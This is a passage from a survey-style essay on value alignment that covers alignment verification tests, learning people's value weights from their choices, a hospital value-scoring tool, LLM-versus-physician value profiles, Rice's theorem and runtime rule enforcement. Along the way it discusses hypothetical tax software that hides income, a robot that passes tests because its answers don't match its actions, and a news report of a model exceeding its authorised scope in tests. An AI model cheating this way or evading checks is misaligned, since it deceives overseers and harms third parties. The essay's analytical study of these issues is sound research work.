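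Passing this test proves exact alignment, but an agent can behave perfectly and still fail it. Suppose Anna doesn't mind whether her return is filed online or by post, but her software ranks filing honestly online first, cheating second and filing honestly by post last. The software always files honestly online, so its behaviour is perfect by her standard. It fails because the test requires both honest options to rank above cheating.

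The tester can recover the weights without seeing them, either by asking for the robot's reward in at most $k$ states, where $k$ is the number of features, or by using its estimates of future reward. She can also ask the robot which of two courses of events it prefers. All of these methods assume the robot answers accurately, so a robot whose actions don't match its answers could pass.

Watching what the robot does avoids that problem but cannot provide certainty. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, because a policy that sometimes chooses badly may choose well every time it is observed. Software that hides income in one tax return out of 100 has a 61% chance of passing 50 checks, and it takes about 300 checks to bring that chance below 5%. They compare three shortcuts for choosing the states in which to check a robot's actions.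 The most accurate one uses states chosen by an algorithm for teaching a reward by demonstration. Checking every state in which the choice matters a lot needed far more checks.

Checking alignment is harder still when the human cannot write down her reward. In a driving simulation, the researchers elicited preferences between pairs of trajectories and built the test from the answers. With a simulated human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of these needed only six of the 100 questions. With real people's preferences, a pilot study reached 72% accuracy. The researchers take this as a hint that the method can work without perfectly shared features. That is fair, but few people would accept a 28% error rate when checking whether an agent drives as they want.

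### Passing in one world and failing in another

The software with weights of 1 and 15 passed, but only for a 10% chance of detection. If that chance falls to 3%, hiding is worth 97.9, which is 17.9 more than declaring. Anna still wants an honest return because honesty is worth 20 to her, but the software now cheats because its weight for honesty is only 15.

A second theorem by Brown and colleagues covers every environment with the same states and the same human reward, whatever the actions and their consequences, and it doesn't require linear features. The tester builds two artificial worlds and asks for the robot's complete policy in each. In both, the robot can stay where it is forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state or the worst one. Suppose the human's rewards run from 0 to 1, a certain state is worth 0.6, and the tolerance is 0.05. From that state, the robot should refuse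 the gamble in the first world, where it has a 55% chance of reaching the best state, and accept it in the second, where the chance is 65%. A robot that gets both right must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65. If it gets both right for every state, its reward is close enough to the human's that its behaviour will be close to optimal under the human's reward in every environment the theorem covers.

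Asking two questions is more work than it sounds, because each answer contains a decision for every state. The tester also needs complete control of the environment and a robot that acts rationally even in worlds that make no sense. Still, the theorem shows that testing across environments has to identify the robot's reward, because good behaviour in one environment is compatible with many different rewards.

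### Where the definitions disagree

Four cases show how much these definitions differ. The first three concern the tax software, where a norm prohibits hiding income and nothing is praised. In the last column, $\epsilon$ is 10.

| Behaviour | Duties and praise | Cooperative game | $\epsilon$-value alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides income for a client who cares only about money | No | Yes | Yes |
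| Hides income for Anna, at a 10% chance of detection | No | No | Yes |
| Declares Anna's income but wastes 30 on fees | Yes | No | No |
| Makes 50 paperclips and 50 staples before it can learn that $\theta$ is 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |

The first row is the most important. A definition based on one person's reward doesn't rule out a machine that helps her cheat everyone else. An alignment equilibrium has the same gap, since a client who values only gain can't improve her score by becoming honest. The definition with duties rules it out, but only because somebody wrote down a norm against it.

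In the second row, hiding the income leaves Anna 7 worse off by her own weights, which is within the tolerance. A tolerance treats a small breach of principle the same way as a small waste of money. The third row shows the opposite problem, that software can respect every norm and still be useless. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues would call its policy ethical but not ethical-optimal.

The office robot in the last row does the best it can with what it knows. For someone with $\theta = 0.9$, however, 90 paperclips would have been worth 81, and the robot's choice is worth only 50. A robot that is still learning can therefore play the cooperative game optimally, given its information, and still fail the verification test, which depends on the result.

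A designer can combine the approaches. In the street example, $R_0$ is the agent's own goal, but the mathematics doesn't require this. If $R_0$ is Anna's reward instead, the ethical-optimal policy is the one that serves her best among those that meet the duties and earn the most praise. For the tax software, that means declaring her income and not wasting her money on fees.

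## Learning values from people instead of writing them down

Every method so far needs somebody to write the values down, whether as properties, weights, duties or judgements of actions, and it is easy to make mistakes in doing so, as the reversed fairness condition for uHelp showed. If the single mothers had instead compared Marta, who mostly asks for help, with Joana, who mostly gives it, they would surely have called Joana the fairer member, and a program that learned from their answers would have got the sign right.

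Value learning tries to infer an explicit specification from such comparisons, or from what people choose and do. It is most attractive when people can recognise a value more easily than they can define it, when there are too many people to interview, or when records of their choices already exist. Writing the specification by hand still makes more sense for a short list of rules that the people affected can read and dispute.

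### Meanings and weights

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* splits the problem in two. The first task is to learn a grounding for each value $v_i$, which is a function $\mathcal{A}_{v_i}$ that scores how well any option serves it. The second is to learn each person's value system from that person's choices. Here a value system is a ranking of the options, and a function $f_j$ produces person $j$'s ranking by combining the scores:

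$$e \preccurlyeq^j e' \iff f_j\big(\mathcal{A}_{v_1}(e),\dots,\mathcal{A}_{v_m}(e)\big) \leq f_j\big(\mathcal{A}_{v_1}(e'),\dots,\mathcal{A}_{v_m}(e')\big)$$

The learner doesn't have to find $f_j$ itself, because any function that gives the same ranking will do.

The split works only if people agree on what the values mean and differ only in how much each one matters to them. The paper notes that this agreement can fail, and gives the two meanings of fairness in uHelp as an example. Somebody also has to supply the list of values in advance.

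For behaviour that unfolds over time, the method uses a Markov decision process with a separate reward $R_{v_i}$ for each value $v_i$. A person's own reward is a weighted sum of these,

$$R_j(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, R_{v_i}(s,a)$$

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Once the groundings are known, learning a person's value system means finding a few numbers.

### Choices that fix a ratio

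The paper's own example has two routes and two values, efficiency and sustainability. The scores are costs, so numbers closer to zero are better. The city route scores -1.8 for efficiency and -2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores -2.1 and -1.2. Suppose Anna takes the motorway. She has given up 0.3 of efficiency for 0.8 of sustainability, so $0.8\,w_{sus} > 0.3\,w_{eff}$, and the ratio $w_{eff}/w_{sus}$ must be below $8/3$. Three more choices narrow it down:

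| The faster route gains in efficiency | It loses in sustainability | Anna's choice | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Greener | Below 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Faster | Above 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | Greener | Below 2.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | Doesn't mind | Exactly 2 |

The first three choices leave a range from 1.8 to 2.25. More choices would shrink that range, but only her indifference in the last row reduces it to a single number. (With a ratio of 2, efficiency has the larger weight, yet she still takes the slower motorway in the first row because it saves so much fuel.)

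Even when the ratio is exact, the claim that efficiency matters twice as much to Anna depends partly on the modeller's choice of units. If the modeller had measured travel time in units half as large, every efficiency score would have doubled and the ratio would have been 1, although Anna's values would be the same.

Her choices also can't be used to infer how much she cares about a value on which the two routes in each pair scored the same. If the routes in each pair were equally safe, safety could have a weight of 0 or 0.97, as long as efficiency and sustainability share the rest two to one. A program that learned from these four choices and later found a dangerous shortcut could not tell whether she would want to take it.

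### Learning what a value means

Behaviour is a poor source for groundings. If someone always picks option a over b and c, their choices don't show whether b is better than c. In the 2026 method, experts therefore compare pairs of trips or other courses of action, including bad ones, on one value at a time.

Knowing only which of two options is better on each value is not enough, either. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, give an example with three options and two values. The first option scores (1, 0) and the second (0, 1). The third could score (0.3, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.7), and the order of the options on each value is the same in both cases. Suppose someone prefers the first option to the second and the second to the third. If the third scores (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two values produce this ranking.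 If it scores (0.3, 0.7), no weights can, because the first preference requires $w_1 > w_2$ and the second requires $w_2 > w_1$.

So the experts also have to state *how much* better one trip is. The answer is a number $y$ between 0 and 1, which the method interprets with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

$$y = \frac{\exp \mathcal{A}_{v}(\tau)}{\exp \mathcal{A}_{v}(\tau) + \exp \mathcal{A}_{v}(\tau')}$$

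Here $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are the two trips. Equal trips get 0.5, and the city route gets 0.574 against the motorway for efficiency. A neural network then adjusts its rewards until they reproduce the experts' numbers. The paper proves that if the match is perfect and a chain of comparisons links all the trips, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, so they rank the trips the same way. If the reward is a weighted sum of $p$ known features, $p+1$ well-chosen trips are enough in principle.

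However, an expert who answers 0.55 instead of 0.574 reduces the difference in efficiency from 0.3 to 0.2. Anna's first choice would then imply that the ratio of her weights is below 4, instead of below 2.67. Few people could answer precisely enough to avoid this error. The paper suggests that experts could instead rate each trip on a fixed scale, and a program could convert the ratings. But if the experts spread their ratings for efficiency twice as widely as those for sustainability, everyone's weight for efficiency relative to sustainability will be half as large as it should be.

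### Learning the weights by imitation

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for the best behaviour under a given reward. Here the algorithm begins with arbitrary weights, works out how an agent with those weights would act, and counts how often it would take each action in each state. It then compares these counts with the person's. If the person gets more efficiency than the simulated agent, the algorithm raises the weight of efficiency. It repeats this process until the agent's behaviour matches the person's.

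The researchers tested both steps in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). Evacuating people from a fierce fire scores high for proximity but can score low for professionalism. In the second, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network.

| | Firefighters | Road network |
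|---|---|---|
| Values | Professionalism, proximity | Sustainability, comfort, efficiency |
| States | 1,200 | 714 |
| Comparisons for learning a grounding | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Pairs ranked correctly with learned groundings and true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Average error in action counts | Below 0.005 | 0 |
| Largest error in any weight | 0.002 | 0.22 |
| Pairs ranked correctly with learned groundings and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |

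In the second column, the imitation is perfect but the weights are wrong. One simulated driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the algorithm returned 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. On these roads, faster segments also tend to use less fuel, so a driver who wants to save time looks like one who also wants to save fuel.

The mistake would matter if the city built a road that was fast but required a lot of fuel. Suppose the road improves efficiency by 1, worsens sustainability by 4 and leaves comfort unchanged. The real driver would take it, but a navigation system using the learned weights would score it $0.447 - 4 \times 0.148 = -0.145$ and avoid it. Brown and colleagues encountered the same problem when verifying robots.

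The conditions were also favourable. The comparisons came from the simulator, which has access to the exact value of $y$. At half a minute each, 10,000 comparisons would take a human expert more than 80 hours. The algorithm also learned the weights from the simulated agents' full policies, whereas a real observer would see only a limited number of trips.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour at all, since no action is then worse than another. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that people's mistakes make the problem harder, because an observer has to infer their preferences and their rationality at the same time. Suppose Anna takes the motorway every day:

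| What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| To save fuel | Correctly | Leaving her alone |
| To save time | She wrongly believes the motorway is faster | Telling her about the city route |
| Either, or neither | She repeats yesterday's route | Asking her |
| To waste fuel | She always picks the worst option for her own aims | Sending her through the city |

The last explanation is absurd, but it fits her commute as well as the first does. Watching her for another year would not show which explanation is correct, because all four predict the same route.

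The 2026 method handles the first problem by allowing only weighted sums of a few groundings, which it learns separately from the experts. This rules out giving everything zero weight, but the method can still confuse correlated values. For the second problem, it assumes that people choose rationally by their values and that anything else, such as habit, only breaks ties. This assumption leaves mistakes out of the model but doesn't show how to recognise them in people.

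Even if we allow for some randomness in people's choices, we still have to assume how carefully they choose. If Anna takes the motorway on 55% of days, she could be a careful chooser with a ratio of 2 or a careless one with a ratio of 1. The simulated firefighters chose with some randomness, and how often they took each action showed how strongly they preferred it. But the algorithm used the same formula for randomness as the firefighters did, and nobody knows that formula for a real person.

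The tax example shows how a learner can misjudge someone's values from their behaviour. With a 10% chance of detection, Anna gains 13 on average by hiding her income, and the expected gap between her and Ben widens from 40 to 55. If the values are equality and her own prosperity, a learner will conclude that she values narrowing the gap by 1 at less than 0.87 of her own money. But she may vote for higher taxes and stricter enforcement, and hide her income only because she thinks everyone else does.

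### Adding people's reasons

One way to tell such explanations apart is to ask people why they made a choice. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's critique as a reason for doing so. The study used a Dutch consultation in which 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six energy policies. Of them, 876 also explained at least one of their choices in writing, and annotators had marked the values mentioned in the 3,229 written explanations.

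The estimate starts with a matrix of which values are relevant to which policies. A value counts as relevant if at least 20 explanations of that policy mention it:

| | Municipality leads | Residents do it themselves | Market decides | Few large sites | Storage | Major supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
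| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A program estimates a ranking from choices alone by giving each value all the points that the participant gave to policies for which it is relevant. This ranking is less informative than it seems, because cost-effectiveness is relevant to every policy, so it gets all 100 points and comes first, or joint first, for every participant. Self-determination can never rank above nature, because nature is relevant to every policy for which self-determination is. All five values are relevant to the first two policies, which received more than half of all points on average, so those points raise every value equally.

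The written reasons can correct this. Suppose a resident gives 60 points to residents doing it themselves, because people should decide for themselves, and 40 to a few large sites, without giving a reason. From her choices alone, cost-effectiveness and nature get 100 each and the other values get 60. But she mentioned only self-determination, so the program assumes that the two values ranked above it were not relevant to her first choice and removes them from that choice, which lowers their scores to 40. It then uses her explanation to break the tie at 60, which puts self-determination first.

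That seems right, but leadership and cooperation now rank above cost-effectiveness, although she mentioned none of the three. Leadership and cooperation were not deleted because they had initially ranked equal to self-determination.

Liscio and colleagues compared the estimates with those of human evaluators and found that resolving conflicts between participants' choices and reasons improved the estimates. They also proposed asking participants to check how a language-processing model had interpreted their reasons, starting with the participants whose choices and reasons disagreed most. In a simulation that used stored annotations as the participants' answers, this order did not work substantially better than standard ways of choosing whom to ask.

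Liscio and colleagues' method rests on the philosophical view that to value something is to treat it as a reason when deliberating, so the values behind a choice should appear in a person's explanation of it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral choices come from intuition rather than reasoning. If he is right, people may be explaining their choices after the fact, and a resident who dislikes wind turbines may write about cost because it sounds more respectable. Liscio and colleagues reply that they want to support public participation, where the reasons people are willing to give matter in themselves, rather than model how people make moral decisions.

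### Nine train journeys per person

In their 2025 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues applied value learning to the choices of real people. In a Swiss survey, 388 travellers had each chosen between two train connections nine times. The connections differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the time between trains. The researchers assumed that time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort were the values guiding these choices. They defined a connection as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. If it was better on only one of the two, the model could rate either connection as more comfortable.

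The program looks for groups of travellers who share a value system. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best reproduce their choices, adjusts the weights and the groundings, and repeats.

| Model | Choices reproduced | Out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Groundings fixed first, then one value system | 75.0% | 6.8 |
| One value system, learned together with the groundings | 80.7% | 7.3 |
| Two groups | 81.5% | 7.3 |
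| Three groups | 84.5% | 7.6 |
| One reward with no values | 96.4% | 8.7 |

Two groups scored best on the researchers' own measure, which rewards distinct groups and a good fit. The researchers preferred three because the second group hardly improved the fit. About 262 travellers were in a group with a weight of 0.92 on comfort, 88 in one that mostly valued time, and 38 in one that mostly valued cost. The groups also differed in why people were travelling, which is good evidence that they reflect something real, because the algorithm was not given this information. In the time group, 23% were on business trips, compared with 9% overall, and shoppers were about twice as common in the cost group as among all travellers.

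It is weaker evidence that the largest group values *comfort*. With a single value system, comfort got a weight of 0.99, although no traveller had said that comfort mattered or what it was. The researchers had left comfort undefined in 28% of cases, and they suspect that this explains the weight. The model could satisfy every comparison they had specified and use the undefined cases to predict choices, so "comfort" may partly mean whatever made people choose a train.

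The researchers take the last row as a sign that people's preferences are more complicated than a weighted sum of simple values. But the network has roughly 2,700 parameters and there are only 3,492 choices, so it may have partly memorised them, and its result may be a weaker argument for leaving values out than it looks.

### A good fit and a useless policy

Predicting people's choices is also easier than acting on them. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 15 firefighters with five different value systems. Rewards learned from a fixed set of comparisons reproduced 91.5% of the firefighters' preferences, but the policies trained on those rewards performed badly, falling short of the best possible result by up to about 47.

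A policy is optimised for the highest score, which may come from behaviour the comparisons never covered. The remedy was to keep asking the simulated firefighters about the behaviour the current policies produced. This raised the share of reproduced preferences to 96.8% and cut the shortfall to about 0.2.

In a driving simulation with 28 agents and 14 value systems, the same method reproduced 90.8% of preferences but found only four to six groups. It reproduced just 75% of the agents' comparisons about comfort. Unlike real people, these agents answered every question consistently and never got tired.

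### Approving a learned value

A learned value system can cover thousands of people who would never fill in a table of weights, and it can be updated as they make new choices. But those people have not agreed to it and may not know it exists. A traveller could object to a weight of 0.92 for comfort because she chose those trains only when she had a heavy suitcase. She could not check how the model scores comfort, because the scoring is hidden in a neural network. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list the difficulty of interpreting learned groundings among the limitations of their method.

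The groundings and the weights don't have to be learned together. People could agree on groundings that they can read, and a program could then learn only the weights. The first two rows of the train table give a rough idea of how much accuracy this would lose. Fixing the groundings before looking at the choices reduced the number of correctly predicted choices by about half a choice out of nine per traveller.

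Slightly less accurate predictions seem acceptable if they let us know what a value means, particularly when the system will allocate medical care or benefits. If it only recommends trains, most travellers would probably prefer the better predictions. In either case, people should be able to correct the weights the system gives their values, because a learner that assumes they choose rationally will count their habits and mistakes as values.

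## Testing the verdict outside the model

A norm or policy serves people's values to the calculated degree provided that the world changes state and agents act as modelled, and that the groundings capture what people mean by those values. Tzeng and Dignum distinguish verification, which establishes that a system correctly implements the specified values, from validation, which establishes that its decisions agree with what people value. The formulas belong almost entirely to verification, so a proof that a tax scores 0.3 for equality remains valid even if nobody pays the tax in practice.

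Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge that scoring someone's behaviour requires a model of it. They leave the choice of model open and assume that the scores for each property can be obtained. In practice, the model may not match the world, agents may break the norms, and people may change their values after someone has written them down.

### End-of-life decisions at a Barcelona hospital

Sierra, Osman and several colleagues are trying to apply the approach with doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, starts from the hospital's five-level scale of treatment intensity. At level 1 doctors do everything to prolong life, and at level 5 they provide only comfort. Staff agree on a level with the patient or a representative. Each level has its own norms, which exclude intensive care from level 3 onwards, for example.

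In the planned tool, a doctor enters the actions she is considering. The tool reports how well each one fits the scale and how far it promotes or demotes four bioethical values: autonomy, beneficence (benefiting the patient), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. It also covers cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life.

The doctors have begun to write up cases for the tool. One concerns a 73-year-old at level 4 with less than six months to live. A doctor inserted a catheter into the patient's abdomen, which the doctors who wrote up the case described as not useful but done for comfort. They judged that this promoted autonomy, beneficence, pain control and quality of life, but demoted non-maleficence, justice and cost efficiency.

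If every promotion counts as 1 and every demotion as -1, the catheter averages 0 on the four bioethical values and 1/7, or about 0.14, on all seven. The positive score comes from pain control and quality of life, which are hard to separate from beneficence. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, but until they resolve it, the same benefit can count up to three times.

### Turning doctors' judgements into formulas

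The tool needs a concrete meaning for each value. *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2024) describes several months of discussions with three doctors. For beneficence and non-maleficence, the doctors chose relevant facts about the patient, such as expected survival, frailty and discomfort, which the score compares before and after the action. For autonomy, they settled on three norms: staff must inform patients (unless they prefer not to know), respect their wishes, and not pressure them. They found no usable norms for justice, which depends on how the hospital treats other patients.

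One suggested formula for the first two values subtracts each fact's score after the change from its score before, then adds up the differences. Suppose a patient's independence rises from 1 to 2 on a scale where higher is better, and her discomfort falls from 2 to 1. The sum is $(1-2)+(2-1)=0$, although she is better off in both respects. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues note that each scale has to be designed to suit the formula, which here means reversing the independence scale.

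They found the discussions too slow for settling the exact functions, so they designed a study to infer them from judgements. It starts from 75 real cases and varies them to produce 150 synthetic ones. Ten doctors and nurses then take part in two phases:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per person | 15 | 45 different ones |
| People per case | 1 | 3 |
| Diagnosis | Shown | Hidden |
| Task | Predict how the action will change the patient | Judge whether it promotes, demotes or doesn't affect each value |

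A program then searches for a formula $f$ that fits the answers without being too complicated:

$$f^* = \underset{f}{\arg\max}\;\big(\mathit{Aff}(f) - \lambda\,\mathit{Comp}(f)\big)$$

$\mathit{Aff}$ measures how closely the formula matches the answers, $\mathit{Comp}$ counts its arithmetic operations, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for complexity. As written, the search has a trivial solution, because a formula may use the participant's own answer as a variable. A formula that repeats the answer fits perfectly and needs no operations. This is presumably a mistake, and removing that variable fixes it.

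The design also does not test whether the model describes patients correctly. In the second phase, participants judge outcomes that a colleague predicted, so a formula could match every judgement and still be wrong about what happens to real patients. The study hides the diagnosis on the hypothesis that the diagnosis does not affect the values once the other facts are known. The doctors involved agree, although they were trained always to look at the diagnosis. Showing it to half the participants would test the hypothesis.

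Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2025) go from scoring actions to writing rules in a later extended abstract, *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols*. Their algorithm learns the scores from labelled cases, finds the Pareto front of actions for each kind of patient, and lets the user pick one, which then becomes obligatory. They state that the resulting protocol is value-aligned "by construction", but this doesn't follow. Suppose one action scores 0.1 for autonomy and -1 for the other three values, while the only alternative scores 0 for autonomy and 1 for the others. The first scores higher for autonomy and the second for everything else, so both are on the front and the user may make the first one obligatory.

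Descriptions of the tool also differ on its purpose. *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* stresses that the tool would make no statements about right and wrong. *Medical Protocols*, a page by VALAWAI, the EU-funded project behind the tool, envisions a system that suggests which actions are recommended and which are not. A tool that only informs needs accurate scores for each value, but if it recommends actions, someone also has to test how it trades the values off.

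### Comparing scores with people's judgements

None of the hospital papers reports results from the study or compares a computed score with what clinicians or patients think. Nor do Montes and Sierra make this comparison for their tax rules. The nearest evidence in the work on learning values is that models could reproduce most of the train travellers' choices, but a traveller can choose the train a model predicts without agreeing that it is the comfortable one.

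A fair test would use cases that weren't used to fit the formula, and it would have to allow for disagreement among the judges. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) measured that disagreement for the same four bioethical values in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* Eight physicians labelled the options in 50 clinical dilemmas as promoting, violating or being neutral towards each value. On average, two physicians gave the same label 59% of the time. Most disagreements (83%) were over whether an option affected a value at all, so opposite labels were uncommon. On cases like these, a formula that agreed with a physician 59% of the time would do as well as another physician.

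### Online institutions and policy simulations

An online platform can control its users' behaviour more fully than a hospital can control its staff's. Pablo Noriega, a co-author of the framework of Sierra and colleagues, works with other researchers to design online institutions, in which people and programs interact through software that enforces the rules. The designers choose these rules with values in mind. In the review by McKinlay and colleagues, a paper by Noriega's group supplied more excerpts than any other on the themes of values and the design of value-aligned systems.

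The uHelp app is a small, working example of a platform designed around a value. Anyone can install it, and fairness emerged as an important value in meetings with its potential users. But Osman and d'Inverno chose the figures behind its score of 0.475 for illustration, so that score doesn't describe a real community. The developers could test the scoring method by using records from several communities to calculate their scores, then asking members how fair they find the app.

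uHelp also cannot enforce its rules outside the platform. If it stops Marta from asking for more help, she can phone another member. The app will then record fewer requests and, if the sign of $p_1$ is corrected, give her a better score for the same behaviour.

Policy simulations face the opposite difficulty, because they model a whole society without controlling any of it. Examples include the tax model and a 2022 proposal by Curto, Montes and colleagues to use norm optimisation against poverty by acting on discrimination. The tax model assumes that its ten evaders will keep trying to evade tax whatever the fine, so fines can make them poorer but can't deter them. A real tax authority relies on deterrence, and would have no reason to trust a fine that the search chose without accounting for it.

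A natural way to test such a model is to give it the situation before a past reform and compare its prediction with what happened. A good match would be evidence that the model describes the world accurately, but people would still have to say whether they found the outcome fair.

### When agents break the norms

The frameworks that score norms derive behaviour from them. Osman and d'Inverno describe how a system's norms can help map out its possible states, and a program then checks how well those states satisfy the relevant properties. Sierra and colleagues also assume that agents comply with the norms, so the map excludes states that agents can reach only by breaking a rule.

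In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. An authorised scope is a norm in the sense used by these frameworks. A modeller who inferred the system's behaviour from that norm would have left out the behaviour that worried its developers.

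Adding a compliance rate to the model helps, but the average score can still be high when most tasks include a violation. Suppose an action scores 0.6 when the agent obeys the norm and -0.8 when it doesn't. With 95% compliance, the average is $0.95 \times 0.6 - 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.53$. But if the agent performs 20 actions per task and each carries the same independent risk, it breaks the norm at least once in 64% of tasks. For a norm whose violation does serious damage, the 64% matters more than the average.

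Breaking a norm can also serve the values behind it. The catheter went against the norms for the patient's level, and according to the entry, the patient should have been at level 3. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues intend their tool partly to help staff decide when to break a protocol. A model for that purpose has to include the forbidden actions and score their consequences, since otherwise it can't distinguish a doctor who relieves pain from one who ignores the patient's wishes.

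### Sampling a language model's decisions

Nobody has a transition system for a language model. The model produces text from billions of learned numbers, and its developers cannot list its states or read off what it will do in them. Combining several models makes their behaviour harder to predict. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, that new behaviour can emerge among interacting agents even when predefined rules govern the interaction.

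Researchers can put a model in many situations and score its choices against explicit values. Asking it about its values is less reliable, because language models' choices often differ from their stated values, as do physicians'. Chandak and colleagues therefore gave 12 language models and 25 American physicians the same 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. A language model had drafted the dilemmas, and physicians had rejected 60 of the 110 candidates they reviewed. Each physician answered once and each model ten times.

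For every case $i$ and value $v$, the researchers coded an option as 1 if it promotes the value, -1 if it violates it and 0 otherwise. The difference between the two options is $\Delta_{i,v}$. They then looked for the weights $w_v$ that best explain the choices:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \sum_v w_v\,\Delta_{i,v}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of choosing the first option. A second formula converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%:

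$$\pi_v = \frac{\exp(w_v/T)}{\sum_{u}\exp(w_u/T)}, \qquad T = 0.262$$

The physicians as a group gave autonomy a 43.7% share. Eight of the 12 models had profiles no further from the group's than those of 95% of individual physicians. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8%.

The small $T$ magnifies differences between the weights, so these shares look more decisive than they are. Suppose one option promotes autonomy, the other promotes a different value, and nothing else is at stake. If the other three values share the remaining 56.3% equally, the physicians' profile predicts that they choose autonomy about 56% of the time. For a model that gives autonomy 6.1%, with the rest also shared equally, the prediction is about 39%. Yet most models gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in about four fifths of the cases, so something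 other than the four weights must settle most individual decisions.

The researchers also tested how stable the results were:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Same text, run again | 3% of decisions changed |
| Value-laden sentences reworded | Under 9% changed |
| Value-laden sentences reversed in meaning | 23% changed |
| Other physicians' value labels used | The top value stayed the same for 6 of 12 models |

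The models responded more to values than to wording, which supports the method. But the last row shows that a claim such as "this model puts beneficence first" depends heavily on who labelled the cases. Comparisons with the physicians depended less on the labels. When the models were ranked by distance from the physicians' profile, 59 of the 66 pairs of models kept their order under the new labels.

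The models' consistency is a concern. In the median case, the physicians split about 18 to 7, so two chosen at random would disagree 42% of the time. A patient who asks a second physician therefore has a fair chance of hearing the other side, but asking the same model again would almost certainly produce the same answer. The models' written explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, so someone who read only the explanations could miss how consistently a model chose the same side.

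None of this gives a degree of alignment, because a profile close to those of 25 physicians, recruited mainly through academic hospitals, isn't necessarily right for a particular patient. The models also only gave advice on a fixed text. An agent that can order tests or change a prescription can go wrong in ways that a choice between two options doesn't reveal.

### What no general procedure can decide

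Sampling doesn't show what a system would do in untested cases. A procedure that could decide whether any given program is aligned would solve this, but Rice's theorem, a 1950s result in the theory of computation, rules it out. The theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't.

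The proof works by showing that such a procedure would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops running, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. Suppose a checker could identify every misaligned program, and that a program which never does anything counts as aligned. Take any program $P$ and build a new one, $Q$, that first runs $P$ and then files a false tax return. If $P$ never stops, $Q$ never gets round to the return and is aligned. If $P$ stops, $Q$ is misaligned. The checker's verdict on $Q$ would therefore reveal whether $P$ stops, which no procedure can do for every $P$. (If doing nothing counts as misaligned, $Q$ can file an honest return instead, and the same argument works.)

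In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues apply the theorem to AI. They conclude that developers should build systems from operations already proven to be aligned, and ensure that these systems always halt, rather than train an arbitrary system and try to establish its alignment afterwards.

Requiring the system to halt is not enough by itself. Suppose $Q$ is changed so that, given a number $n$, it runs $P$ for only $n$ steps and files a false return if $P$ has stopped by then. This version always halts, but deciding whether it is honest for every $n$ still means deciding whether $P$ ever stops. The restriction also has to limit the possible inputs or, as Melo and colleagues propose, the parts from which the system is built.

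Most of the formal frameworks already restrict their systems enough that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to them. The ten-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, has $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible games, and a computer can check them all. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a language model that reads and writes a limited amount of text either, because a finite number of cases can in principle be checked. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about $10^{47}$ possible inputs of just ten fragments, which is too many to check in practice.

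### Rules enforced at run time

A less ambitious approach is to check each action just before the agent performs it. It is much easier to decide whether one tax return is honest than whether tax software will ever file a dishonest one.

In *AgentSpec* (2025), Wang, Poskitt and Sun describe a language for writing such rules for agents based on language models. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the action. They report that their rules prevented unsafe behaviour in over 90% of cases with agents that run code, and all hazardous actions in tasks with simulated robots.

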